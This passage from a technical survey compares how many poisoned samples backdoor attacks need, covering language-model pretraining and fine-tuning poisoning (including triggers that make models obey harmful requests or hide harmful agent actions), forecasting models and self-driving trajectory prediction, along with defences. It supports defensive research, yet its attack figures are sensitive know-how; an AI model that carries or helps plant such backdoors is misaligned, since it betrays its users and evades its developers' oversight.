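These runs include the comparison missing from the image–caption experiment. In runs of the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor at 0.0028 percent of the tokens, while 250 succeeded at 0.0018 percent. The largest model learned the backdoor at a rate 17 times lower than the rate at which the smallest model failed to learn it. These results are consistent with a required minimum number of documents but not with a required minimum percentage.

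The team tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the results at the end of training support the word "near-constant" in the title only roughly. They would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240. The experiment does rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the data, because the standard dataset for the largest model was more than 20 times the size of the one for the smallest. The measurements during training are more precise. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar point in every set-up, after the models had seen about the same number of them.

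Model size and dataset size also grew together in most of these comparisons. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would help the attacker, while the extra clean text might hinder the attack. The number of poisoned samples needed could stay constant because these two effects cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual data are evidence against much cancelling, at least for the two smaller models, because the amount of text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same.

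If an attacker had to poison a fixed 0.1 percent of the largest model's training text, they would need about 155,000 documents of this length, 620 times as many as the 250 that worked. A defender looking for those 250 documents in 260 billion tokens would have to find about one per billion tokens. Even a fixed percentage may be within an attacker's reach, though. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that someone who edits Wikipedia at the right moments could poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text.

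### Language switching and dense batches

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming training from saved intermediate versions of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The team measured attack success directly and checked that a similar phrase did not cause the switch.

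In runs of 300 updates, the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor's success at any point depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. At lower rates, the model trained on more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned samples, but this made little difference to the result.

How the poisoned samples were spread across batches did matter. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 text samples each, and the model needed more poisoned samples in total when 50 percent of a batch was poisoned than when 10 percent was. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned text. Five hundred similar samples in one batch produce only one update, so most of them add little.

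In an extreme case, the team took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from the middle and from near the end, and trained each on only poisoned text. All three had high attack success after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already seen. Four batches contain 4,096 samples, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The two experiments also differed in response, model and learning rate, so the density of poisoned samples probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap does show that 250 is not a constant that applies to all backdoors.

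### Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 100,000 examples

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of questions and answers so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that the model would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. For each poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

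They fitted formulas to the results with a program that searches for simple equations. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

where *n* is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For an attack success rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The dataset grows a hundredfold, the required count grows by about a tenth, and the rate falls from 3 percent to 0.034 percent. For the Pythia tests, the program found a formula that does not contain *n* at all. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same points, so the formulas are better as summaries of these tests than as predictions for larger datasets.

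The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor exceeded an 80 percent success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those counts are 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the largest.

The learning rate changed the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the dataset size did. On 1,000 examples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20. Higher learning rates also reduced the number for Llama. In the Mithridates audits, the engineer's settings also changed the resistance point, so a poisoned-example count, like a poisoning rate, applies only to the training pipeline in which it was measured.

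Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold for a different backdoor, whose poisoned examples paired a harmful request with the single word "Sure". In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the attack's success levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000.

### Larger LLaMA models at higher rates

One earlier result seems to contradict this pattern. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, to label the emotion in short messages. The clean dataset had 16,000 examples. They concluded that larger models are harder to backdoor, because the three sizes needed poisoning rates of 3, 5 and 10 percent for stable, high success. The table shows attack success.

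| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 480 | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 800 | 98.3% | 99.97% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% | 2,400 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The evidence for a trend with model size is weak. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the smallest model was the hardest to backdoor. The largest reached 96.5 percent success at a rate of 3 percent, fell to 50.3 percent at 5 percent and recovered at 10 percent. If the criterion were the lowest rate at which success reached 90 percent, the largest model would need a lower rate than the middle one. Huang and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, but that doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

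All three models trained on the same dataset, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It tests only whether a larger model needs more poisoned examples when the data stay the same. Its results on this question disagree with those of Carlini and Terzis, who found larger models easier to backdoor.

The backdoor was harder to learn because its trigger consisted of two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the message. The backdoor was supposed to activate only when both were in the right place. To teach the model this condition, Huang and colleagues added five sets of "negative" examples, each as large as the poisoned set. These examples contained only one of the words, or both in the wrong places, and kept the correct answer. At a nominal rate of 10 percent, the model trained on 16,000 clean examples,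 1,600 poisoned ones and 8,000 negative ones, so the poisoned examples made up 6.25 percent of the total.

The negative examples partly work against the backdoor because they teach the model to answer correctly when it sees the trigger words, whereas the ordinary text in the pretraining experiment did not involve the trigger. Raising the poisoning rate added more negative examples along with those that teach the backdoor. Huang and colleagues think this explains the occasional drops in success, because a model can learn the negative examples too well and stop responding to the trigger altogether.

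The extra examples also made the backdoor more precise. The largest model gave the attacker's label to 39 percent of messages containing only the second trigger word at a 1 percent poisoning rate, but to only 0.4 percent at a 10 percent rate. On another model, GPT-J, raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent increased attack success from 82 to 96 percent and reduced false responses to the first word from 33 to 3 percent. An attacker who wants a precise trigger may therefore need more poisoned examples than one who only wants a high success rate.

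Two other differences could matter. Huang and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, while the pretraining experiment trained every weight. Their attacker also controls the whole training process and so has little reason to limit the amount of poisoned data.

The two studies differ less in their numbers of poisoned samples than in their poisoning rates. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model mostly failed to learn the backdoor from 160 poisoned examples and learned it fully from 480. The attack on the pretrained models failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. The nominal rates at which the attacks worked, 3 percent and at most 0.0035 percent, differ by a factor of at least 850, mainly because a pretraining dataset is so much larger.

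### Different counts for different tasks

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs can stay the same across dataset sizes for one task but differ between tasks. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy poisoned three text datasets without changing the labels. In their test at seven poisoning rates, 225 to 450 poisoned film reviews achieved nearly 100 percent success, but about 770 poisoned hate-speech comments achieved only 60 percent.

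Their results at a fixed poisoning rate of 2 percent show that attack success also depends on the trigger. The table gives attack success on the language model BERT when the attacker chose the texts to poison at random. One trigger was an inserted nonsense word, and the other was a rewrite of the whole text in a biblical style.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Poisoned texts | Inserted word | Biblical style |
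|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 234 | 450 | 6.5% | 81.7% |
| SST2 review sentences | 19 | 138 | 93.1% | 28.0% |
| HateSpeech comments | 18 | 154 | 96.4% | 0% |

The word trigger worked better on short texts and the style trigger on long ones, probably because one extra word stands out in a sentence but hardly matters in a long review, while a long text gives the model more of the style to learn from. With the word trigger, 138 poisoned sentences were enough for a strong backdoor, but 450 poisoned reviews were not. No single percentage or number of poisoned samples fits these results.

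Researchers who fine-tune language models still choose rates separately for each task. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2 percent of the data for a task about unnecessary refusals, 5 percent for multiple-choice questions and 10 percent for judging the sentiment of tweets. Attack success ranged from 82 to 100 percent. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between tasks mean little. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, success was at most 30 percent. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs may therefore also depend on the training method.

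### Why extra clean data dilute a backdoor so little

Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, which is probably the main reason adding more of them has so little effect. Training on a document about cooking changes the model's weights, but it doesn't teach the model to drop its learned response to a nonsense phrase. The negative examples in the composite attack do train against the learned response.

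Peinemann and colleagues use the same idea to prove that one very large poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear classifier. Training cannot converge until that example scores 1 or higher for the attacker's class, and clean examples counteract this only to the extent that they overlap with the poisoned one.

This does not prove that the count stays constant for language models, because the required size of the poisoned example grows with the number of clean examples, and no one can make a token in a document a thousand times stronger.

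Training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor relies on. Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, and attack success slowly declined. The speed of the decline varied between models that had all started near 100 percent. This effect might explain why 75 images were no longer enough in datasets of more than a million, and why 20 poisoned examples failed on the largest dataset in Wang and colleagues' tests of code models. Both results suggest that dataset size matters more when the number of poisoned samples is close to the minimum needed than when it is well above it.

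Theoretical work also still uses percentages. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the amount of poison as a share of tokens in its experiments with gibberish and language switching, which use language models of four sizes. Its subtitle, *Regime-Dependent Scaling Exponents*, indicates that the effect of poisoning scales differently under different conditions.

### Larger models, harder behaviours and later training

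The largest model in the 72 pretraining runs had 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) extends the range to 24 billion with a family of English–French language models whose developers planted language-switching triggers in the pretraining text. The 1.5-billion-parameter version switched language more than 89 percent of the time for both triggers, and the 8-billion and 24-billion versions did so more than 98 percent of the time. The larger models were at least as easy to backdoor, but success rates alone are not enough to determine the smallest number of documents that would have worked.

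Souly and colleagues tested only simple responses: gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests. They leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more poisoned data. They did not test forecasting or driving models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines backdoors of that kind, planted in the pretraining text and tracked through several later stages of training. In one test, models had to turn plain-English requests into computer commands. After the later training stages, none of the poisoned models gave the attacker's command in this test when the trigger was absent. On another set of prompts without the trigger, they gave it at most 0.06 percent of the time. Models with clean pretraining data scored zero on every test of the backdoor. These results show that an agentic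 backdoor can stay hidden on ordinary requests, but they do not show how many poisoned documents are needed to create one.

A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive fine-tuning before it can affect users. As a simplified version of safety training, Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and attack success fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent. These examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who does not know about the backdoor might not manage to do the same. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to a model at the end of pretraining, and a backdoor that survives realistic safety training could require more.

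## Time series forecasting: counting poisoned time steps, variables and windows

Souly and colleagues could count poisoned documents because each document was a separate piece of text. A forecasting model usually learns from thousands of overlapping windows cut from one long record, such as the traffic counts from a network of road sensors. Altering a few minutes of the record alters every window that overlaps them. The poisoning rate therefore depends on whether researchers count time steps, windows or inserted triggers. It also depends on how many of the recorded variables the attacker altered.

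### Classification, where the image conventions still fit

Researchers began with time series classification because it resembles image classification, according to *Mind the Intention* (2026), a paper on attacks on forecasts for electricity networks. In a set of heart recordings, for instance, each recording is one training example with one label. The poisoning rate is the share of recordings the attacker altered, and attack success has its usual meaning.

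In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), Jiang, Ma and colleagues poisoned and relabelled 10 percent of the series in each of 13 datasets. They compared several triggers on three types of classifier. The averages in the table are calculated from their results.

| Trigger | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start of the series | 52% |
| Fixed pattern over peaks or troughs | 54% |
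| Repeated power-line noise | 74% |
| Generated for each series; attacker only supplies data | 82% |
| Generated for each series; attacker also runs the training | 99% |

Fixed patterns are the closest equivalent of the patch in *BadNets*, which worked on about 99 percent of handwritten digits when 10 percent of the images were poisoned. At the same rate, fixed patterns worked on only about half of the time series. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a time series has fewer values than an image, and because genuine peaks can mask a sudden jump. They tested no other rate, so their results don't show whether more poisoning would have made the fixed patterns work more often.

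Ten percent also meant very different numbers of examples, from about two of the 16 training series in the standard split of KickvsPunch, the smallest dataset, to about 890 of the 8,926 in the largest. Success rates on KickvsPunch mean little because even the unpoisoned classifiers were right only 51 to 54 percent of the time with two classes.

*TrojanTime* (2025), a later attack on classifiers, also reports clean accuracy and attack success, but its attacker has no access to the original training data. The attacker instead trains a finished model further on examples synthesised from an outside dataset. None of the original data is poisoned, so there is no poisoning rate to compare with the 10 percent in the earlier study.

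### BackTime's two injection rates

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on forecasts of several variables at once. The attacker can alter the training data but does not control the training. The attacker chooses injection points in the record, then inserts the trigger in the four time steps before each point and the target pattern in the seven steps after it. The target pattern is the shape the attacker wants the forecast to follow, such as a cone. A model trained on this record should forecast the pattern whenever its most recent input contains the trigger.

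The attack has two rates:

- The temporal injection rate is the share of time steps that serve as injection points. Lin and colleagues used 3 percent.
- The spatial injection rate is the share of variables that the attacker alters. They used 30 percent.

They don't explain either choice. The 30 percent is a share of variables, so it isn't comparable to the 30 percent of training examples in some image studies. It is also only approximate in datasets with few variables, because the definition requires at least the stated share. A dataset with seven variables would need three of them, or 43 percent.

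At a poisoning rate of 3 percent, the attacker alters 33 percent of the time steps if no two injections overlap, because each injection changes 11 steps. Only 30 percent of the variables are attacked, so this amounts to about 10 percent of all the values in the record. The true share is probably lower, because the attacker picks the points where a clean model forecasts worst, and those are likely to lie close enough together for injections to overlap.

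### One altered record, several percentages

A simpler example shows how far the possible counts can differ. Suppose a record has 10,000 time steps, and the training program cuts it into 24-step windows, moving forward one step at a time, which gives 9,977 windows. The attacker alters 25 well-separated segments of 12 steps each.

A 24-step window can contain a given 12-step segment in 13 positions, and it can touch at least one step of that segment in 35 positions. The attacker's 25 segments therefore give four different rates:

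| What counts as poisoned | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the attacker inserted a segment | 25 | 10,000 steps | 0.25% |
| Altered time steps | 300 | 10,000 steps | 3% |
| Windows that contain a whole segment | 325 | 9,977 windows | 3.3% |
| Windows that touch a segment | 875 | 9,977 windows | 8.8% |

If the attacker altered only 30 percent of the variables, the share of altered values would be 0.9 percent, while the other rates would stay the same.

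The window rates also depend on the window length, which is chosen by the person training the model. With windows of 192 steps instead of 24, 46 percent of the windows would contain at least one of the same 25 segments in full, and 52 percent would contain at least part of one, even if the attacker changed nothing. In image classification, changing the network or the training settings does not affect the poisoning rate.

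BackTime's windows also have 24 steps, with the first 12 as the model's input and the last 12 as its output. Only one window per injection has the whole trigger in the input and the whole target pattern in the output. In the next six windows, the trigger is still complete, but the start of the pattern has moved from the output into the input. Another 27 windows contain some altered steps but don't have both a complete trigger in the input and part of the pattern in the output.

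At a temporal injection rate of 3 percent, the model can learn the full association between trigger and pattern from 3 percent of the windows. If the injections are evenly spaced, it can learn at least part of the association from about 21 percent. The gaps between injections would then be about 22 steps long, so every 24-step window would contain at least one altered step. An image-style poisoning rate for this attack could be 3, 21 or 100 percent, depending on which windows count as poisoned.

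Lin and colleagues handle these partial cases with "soft identification". When they optimise the trigger, they count a window only if its input contains the complete trigger, and they weight it by the share of the target pattern that remains in the forecast period. The seven useful windows get weights of 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 1/7, so each injection counts as four full windows.

### Errors in place of a success rate

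A classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't. A forecast can be close to the target pattern without matching it, so researchers measure the distance. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and reference value:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |forecastᵢ − referenceᵢ|

The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight because it squares the gaps before averaging them and taking the square root. Lin and colleagues calculate both errors on ordinary and triggered inputs. For ordinary inputs, they compare the forecast with what really happened, so a low error means that the model still forecasts well. For triggered inputs, they compare it with the attacker's pattern, so a low error means that the attack worked. Studies of vehicle forecasts use distances in metres for the same purpose.

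The table shows MAE for a cone-shaped pattern, averaged over three forecasting models. The first figure in each pair is for unpoisoned models and measures how far their forecasts were from the pattern on inputs without a trigger. The PEMS datasets contain traffic counts from California, and ETTm1 contains oil temperatures and loads of electricity transformers.

| Dataset | Time steps | Variables | Ordinary forecasting error | Distance from attacker's pattern |
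|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 26,208 | 358 | 17.3 → 18.2 | 35.6 → 17.5 |
| PEMS04 | 16,992 | 307 | 24.3 → 22.6 | 46.8 → 26.2 |
| PEMS08 | 17,856 | 170 | 19.3 → 19.7 | 40.7 → 21.5 |
| Weather | 52,696 | 21 | 12.8 → 8.4 | 94.4 → 15.5 |
| ETTm1 | 69,680 | 7 | 1.25 → 1.14 | 2.58 → 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they forecast ordinary traffic. Comparing these two errors is a useful way to read the last column, because an error has no natural maximum like the 100 percent of a success rate. Errors also depend on the scale of the data, so the 1.41 on ETTm1 does not mean the attack was stronger there than on PEMS03. A researcher could turn errors into a success rate by counting the forecasts that fall within a set distance of the pattern, but the result would depend on the distance chosen.

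On Weather, the poisoned models forecast ordinary inputs much better than the unpoisoned ones, but poisoning is unlikely to be the reason. One of the three unpoisoned models did unusually badly, which suggests that differences of a few points in error on ordinary inputs may come from training rather than the attack.

Here too, the choice of trigger affected the results when the poisoning rate was fixed. On PEMS08, forecasts were 34.7 away from the pattern with a random trigger and 21.5 away with BackTime. On PEMS04, however, a simpler method that runs a forecasting model backwards to find a trigger did as well as BackTime on average. With one of the three models, a random trigger did clearly better than both.

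A low triggered error can also be misleading if the pattern resembles what would have occurred anyway. Lin and colleagues allowed for this in a preliminary test by subtracting a clean model's error on the same triggered data. They sorted the time steps of PEMS03 into ten equal groups by how badly a clean model forecast them, then poisoned one group (10 percent of the steps) at a time. The attack worked better on steps that were hard to forecast, so BackTime selects those.

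*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later attack that can delay the pattern by a different amount for each variable. The paper measures the error on triggered inputs separately for the values that the attacker wanted to change and for all the others. On the Weather dataset, this attack and BackTime each poisoned 3 percent of time steps and 30 percent of variables. They had nearly the same error on the other values (11.6 and 11.4), but on the targeted values the newer attack's error was 3.7 and BackTime's was 23.2. The comparison favours the newer attack, because the test placed patterns at random delays and each BackTime trigger was trained for one fixed delay.

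Defences need a similar correction. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 defences from classification and found that some seemed to work only because they made every forecast worse. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, raised the triggered error for a random trigger on PEMS03 from 17.8 to 19.1, but it also raised the ordinary error from 17.6 to 19.6. They therefore adapted DER, the combined score for defences that BackdoorBench also reports, and called the result the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER):

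FDER = (relative rise in triggered error − relative rise in ordinary error + 1) / 2

The relative rise is 1 minus the ratio of the error before the defence to the error after it. As with DER, a fall counts as zero, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Anti-backdoor learning scored 0.49 in this test.

### Changing the rates

Lin and colleagues varied both injection rates on PEMS03. As the temporal rate rose, the forecasts moved closer to the attacker's pattern, and the attack was still effective at 1.5 percent, half the usual rate. Most image studies also find that a higher poisoning rate makes the attack stronger.

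Raising the spatial rate first strengthened the attack and then weakened it. Altering more variables gives the model more poisoned data, but the attack must also control more variables and learn more relationships between them. Poisoning more images in a single-label image attack, by contrast, does not add outputs to control. The test covers one dataset with 358 variables, so the best spatial rate could well be different for a record with seven.

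The spatial rate also affects detection. Nguyen and colleagues found that defences that accept or reject whole windows gave little protection. They attribute this to the clean variables, which make up 70 percent of each window and mask the signal of the poisoned ones. Their defence, TimeGuard, decides separately for each variable which windows to trust. It raised BackTime's triggered error on PEMS03 from 14.2 to 39.3, while ordinary error rose from 17.6 to 18.0. A version of TimeGuard that judged whole windows gave no protection. TimeGuard still scored 0.75 when every variable was poisoned.

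Nguyen and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a triggered forecast can be from the attacker's pattern. It applies to a simplified forecaster that averages the outcomes of past windows, giving more weight to those that resemble the current input:

distance ≤ (*B*/*P*) × *M*ε / e^(−γσ²) + *L*σ

*P* is the number of poisoned windows and *B* is the number of unpoisoned windows. *M* is the largest gap between an ordinary outcome and the attacker's pattern, and ε is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any unpoisoned window. σ is the typical distance between the triggered input and the poisoned windows, and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. *L* measures how quickly the attacker's pattern changes from one input to another.

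The poisoning rate enters the formula through the ratio *B*/*P*, which is 99 at a rate of 1 percent, 32 at 3 percent and 9 at 10 percent. This ratio is multiplied by ε. If nothing in the clean data resembles the trigger, ε is close to zero and the rate hardly matters, which fits the finding that extra clean text barely dilutes a backdoor in a language model. In forecasting, ε may be larger because *B* includes the overlapping windows that contain only part of a trigger. The last term doesn't depend on the rate and shrinks only if the poisoned windows closely resemble the triggered input. The formula gives an upper limit for a simple model, so it doesn't predict the error of a real forecaster, but it shows why the rate alone cannot determine the strength of an attack.

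### The same rates in later work, and a different one

*Beyond Immediate Activation* and *TimeGuard* both adopted BackTime's rates of 3 and 30 percent, the former explicitly for a fair comparison. Using the same rates did not make the results comparable. On PEMS03, BackTime's triggered error was 17.5 in the original paper, 14.2 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and 22.0 in tests by Liu and colleagues. Nguyen's team used a partly different set of forecasting models, and Liu's team measured only the targeted values, at random delays.

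*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks long forecasts of up to 720 steps, instead defines the poisoning rate as the share of training windows that the attacker selects. The default is 10 percent, but the paper reports that 1 percent is enough. It also replaces the single spatial rate with two, one for the variables that carry the trigger (30 percent by default) and one for the variables whose forecasts change (10 percent), because these need not be the same variables.

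BadTime's 1 percent and BackTime's 3 percent can't be compared directly as measures of strength. BadTime's attacker runs the training, as in *BadNets*, and can give the few poisoned windows extra weight in the loss. BackTime's attacker only supplies the record and relies on the victim's ordinary training. BadTime's rate is also a share of selected windows, while BackTime's is a share of time steps used as injection points.

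## Trajectory prediction: 10 and 30 percent applied to driving data

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go, so that the car can plan its own path. Like other forecasting models, trajectory prediction models learn from short windows cut out of longer recordings. In 2023, two research groups planted backdoors in such models. Messaoud and colleagues first poisoned 10 and 30 percent of the training examples, rates they call typical of computer vision, and then tried a wider range. The second group used rates from 5 to 50 percent. Both reported that 5 percent was enough, but they measured success in almost opposite ways, so their results don't simply confirm each other.

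### Measuring a forecast path

A model trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore, receives a map and two seconds of past positions for the vehicles in view. It then forecasts the next six seconds for one of them, the target vehicle. Positions come twice a second, so each forecast has 12 points. Researchers score a forecast by its distance in metres from a reference path. The average displacement error (ADE) covers all the points, and the final displacement error (FDE) covers only the last one:

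ADE = (1/*T*) Σ ‖forecastₜ − referenceₜ‖

FDE = ‖forecast at step *T* − reference at step *T*‖

Here *T* is the number of points, and the bars mean straight-line distance. If a forecast drifts half a metre further from the reference at every step, its ADE is 3.25 metres and its FDE is 6 metres.

A car approaching a junction might turn or go straight on, so many models output several candidate paths, and researchers score only the one closest to the reference path. Messaoud's team tested both a single forecast and the best of five. Their figures below are for single forecasts unless otherwise noted.

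As in the BackTime tests, the reference depends on whether the input contains the trigger. Messaoud and colleagues compare ordinary forecasts with the path the target vehicle actually drove, and triggered forecasts with the path the attacker chose, so a low error on triggered forecasts means that the attack worked.

### Position and braking triggers at 10 and 30 percent

The attacker in this study can change training examples, including the future paths that serve as labels, but cannot control the training itself. The trigger must be a manoeuvre that another car can drive safely, because the attacker has to perform it later in real traffic. The attacked model was Autobot, which performs well on nuScenes. In the first tests, the attacker's goal was always to make Autobot predict that the target vehicle would brake.

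The training set has 32,186 examples, so a poisoning rate of 10 percent is about 3,219 examples and 30 percent is about 9,656. Messaoud and colleagues compare rates "to measure the strength of the attack", where strength means the amount of poisoned data. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE), in metres, between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's path. Without poisoning, this distance was about 8.4 metres.

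| Trigger | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| A car 25 metres ahead of the target | 5.6 | about 3.4 |
| A car 25 metres behind the target | 5.9 | about 3.4 |
| A braking car at a random position | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| A car that slows, speeds up and slows again in a fixed pattern | – | 2.9 |
| A second car that copies another vehicle's movements | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The unpoisoned model's ADE on ordinary inputs was 3.5 metres. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the forecasts for both position triggers and for the braking car were much further than that from the attacker's path, and missed its last point by 13 to 15 metres. At 30 percent, the position triggers made the model follow the attacker's path about as closely as it forecast ordinary traffic. With the braking car, it followed the path slightly less closely.

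The higher rate also made the model's forecasts on ordinary inputs less accurate. With the position triggers, the ADE on these inputs rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. With the braking trigger at 30 percent, it rose to 5.2 metres, and the FDE rose from 7.8 to about 12 metres. The braking trigger worked poorly at 10 percent, and at 30 percent a developer who tested the model would probably notice that its error was about 50 percent larger than expected.

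The copying car was the easiest trigger to learn and hardly changed the ordinary error. But the attacker would have to control two cars and drive them in step, so the team did not pursue this trigger.

### Why a rare trigger needs fewer examples

A car 25 metres ahead is common in traffic, so the clean data contain many examples with the "trigger" in which the target vehicle drives on. Messaoud and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the higher errors. The model cannot distinguish these examples from the poisoned ones.

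A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the poisoning rate and *q* the share of clean examples that happen to contain the trigger. Among all the training examples with the trigger, the share that teach the attacker's response is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The table applies this formula to three invented values of *q*.

| Clean examples that contain the trigger | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
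|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 36% | 68% |
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |

If a fifth of ordinary examples contain the trigger, poisoning 10 percent of the data leaves the attacker's response in the minority among examples with the trigger. The model then does better on average by predicting ordinary driving, or something between that and braking. At 30 percent, the attacker's response is in the majority, but the model will also predict braking for many ordinary cars that happen to match the trigger. If the trigger is rare in clean data, even 5 percent is enough for poisoned examples to outnumber the clean ones that contain it. Clean examples with the trigger work against the backdoor in the same way as the "negative" examples in the composite attack on LLaMA, which contained only part of the trigger, but they are already present in ordinary traffic data.

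The fixed speed pattern, which the team found by clustering the data and looking for something rare, fits this explanation. At a 30 percent rate, it brought the forecasts to within 2.9 metres of the attacker's path, compared with 4.1 for the braking car, and the ordinary error was 3.8 metres, compared with 5.2. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, though, because the fixed pattern is also the same every time, while the braking pattern depends on the car's starting speed, and a constant trigger should be easier to learn. The attacker can perform the fixed pattern only at certain speeds.

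### Composite triggers at 5 percent

A composite trigger combines a position with a manoeuvre, such as a car that brakes behind the target vehicle. Cars behind the target and braking cars are both common, but the combination is rarer. If 20 percent of clean examples had a car in the right position and 5 percent of those cars braked in the right way, 1 percent of clean examples would contain the full trigger.

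With this trigger, poisoning 5 percent of the data, or about 1,609 examples, was enough to bring the triggered forecasts about as close to the attacker's braking path as ordinary forecasts were to the real one. The average error on ordinary inputs rose by less than a metre. The result is more worrying because drivers seldom have a reason to react to a car braking behind them, so the model learned to base its forecast on a vehicle that should have had almost no influence on it.

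As a check, Messaoud and colleagues measured how far the triggered forecasts were from the target vehicle's actual path. At 5 percent, the ADE by this measure rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres, and the FDE from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. When the attacker's response was a right turn instead, the ADE rose only from 3.5 to 4.6 metres and the FDE from 8 to 11.7 metres.

These averages do not show how often the backdoor worked on triggered inputs. An average shift of 1.1 metres could mean that every forecast moved by about a metre, or that a few turned sharply while the rest stayed the same. In the 2024 conference version of the study, Messaoud and colleagues acknowledge that ADE and FDE cannot clearly define success or failure. They propose the miss rate instead but give no results for it. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the forecasts ends within a fixed distance of the true end point.

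The team tested composite triggers at rates up to 100 percent. Between the extremes, the poisoning rate made little difference. With the turning response, the ordinary error grew noticeably only at around 70 percent, when the training data no longer contained enough normal driving. Even a model trained only on poisoned examples missed the attacker's braking path by more than two metres, probably because that path varies with the target's speed and route.

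The lowest nonzero poisoning rate tested was 5 percent. The curve is steep between 0 and 5 percent, so the experiment gives an upper limit on the rate this backdoor needs, but not the minimum.

The model learned both responses about as well with five candidate paths as with one. Raising the poisoning rate from 10 to 30 percent reduced the distance from the braking path by 0.4 metres and made almost no difference for the turn. The scores are harder to interpret with five candidates, because one may come close to the attacker's path by chance. An unpoisoned model's closest candidate was already within 3.3 metres of the braking path and 2.7 metres of the turn. Counting only the closest candidate can also hide a backdoor, because the ordinary error stays the same if poisoning changes only the other four, and a car's planning software might still use those four.

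### How the defences fared at each rate

Messaoud and colleagues tried three defences against the composite triggers. The simplest uses the maps in the dataset to detect paths that leave the road. In clean data, about 5 percent of examples contained such a path. With the turning response, the share rose to 9 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent and to about 17 percent at a rate of 30 percent. Both figures fit a mixture of clean examples and the attacker's turns in which about 45 percent of the turns leave the road. By the same calculation, a poisoning rate of 5 percent would raise the share to about 7 percent, which a developer could easily take for normal variation.

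The check did not detect the braking response. A braking car stays on its original path and covers less of it, so the share of off-road events fell to 4 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent and to 3 percent at 30 percent.

The second defence hides parts of the input during training to try to keep the model from relying on a single vehicle. The table shows how much each version changed the ADE in metres. A higher number means a less accurate model in the second column and a weaker backdoor in the last two.

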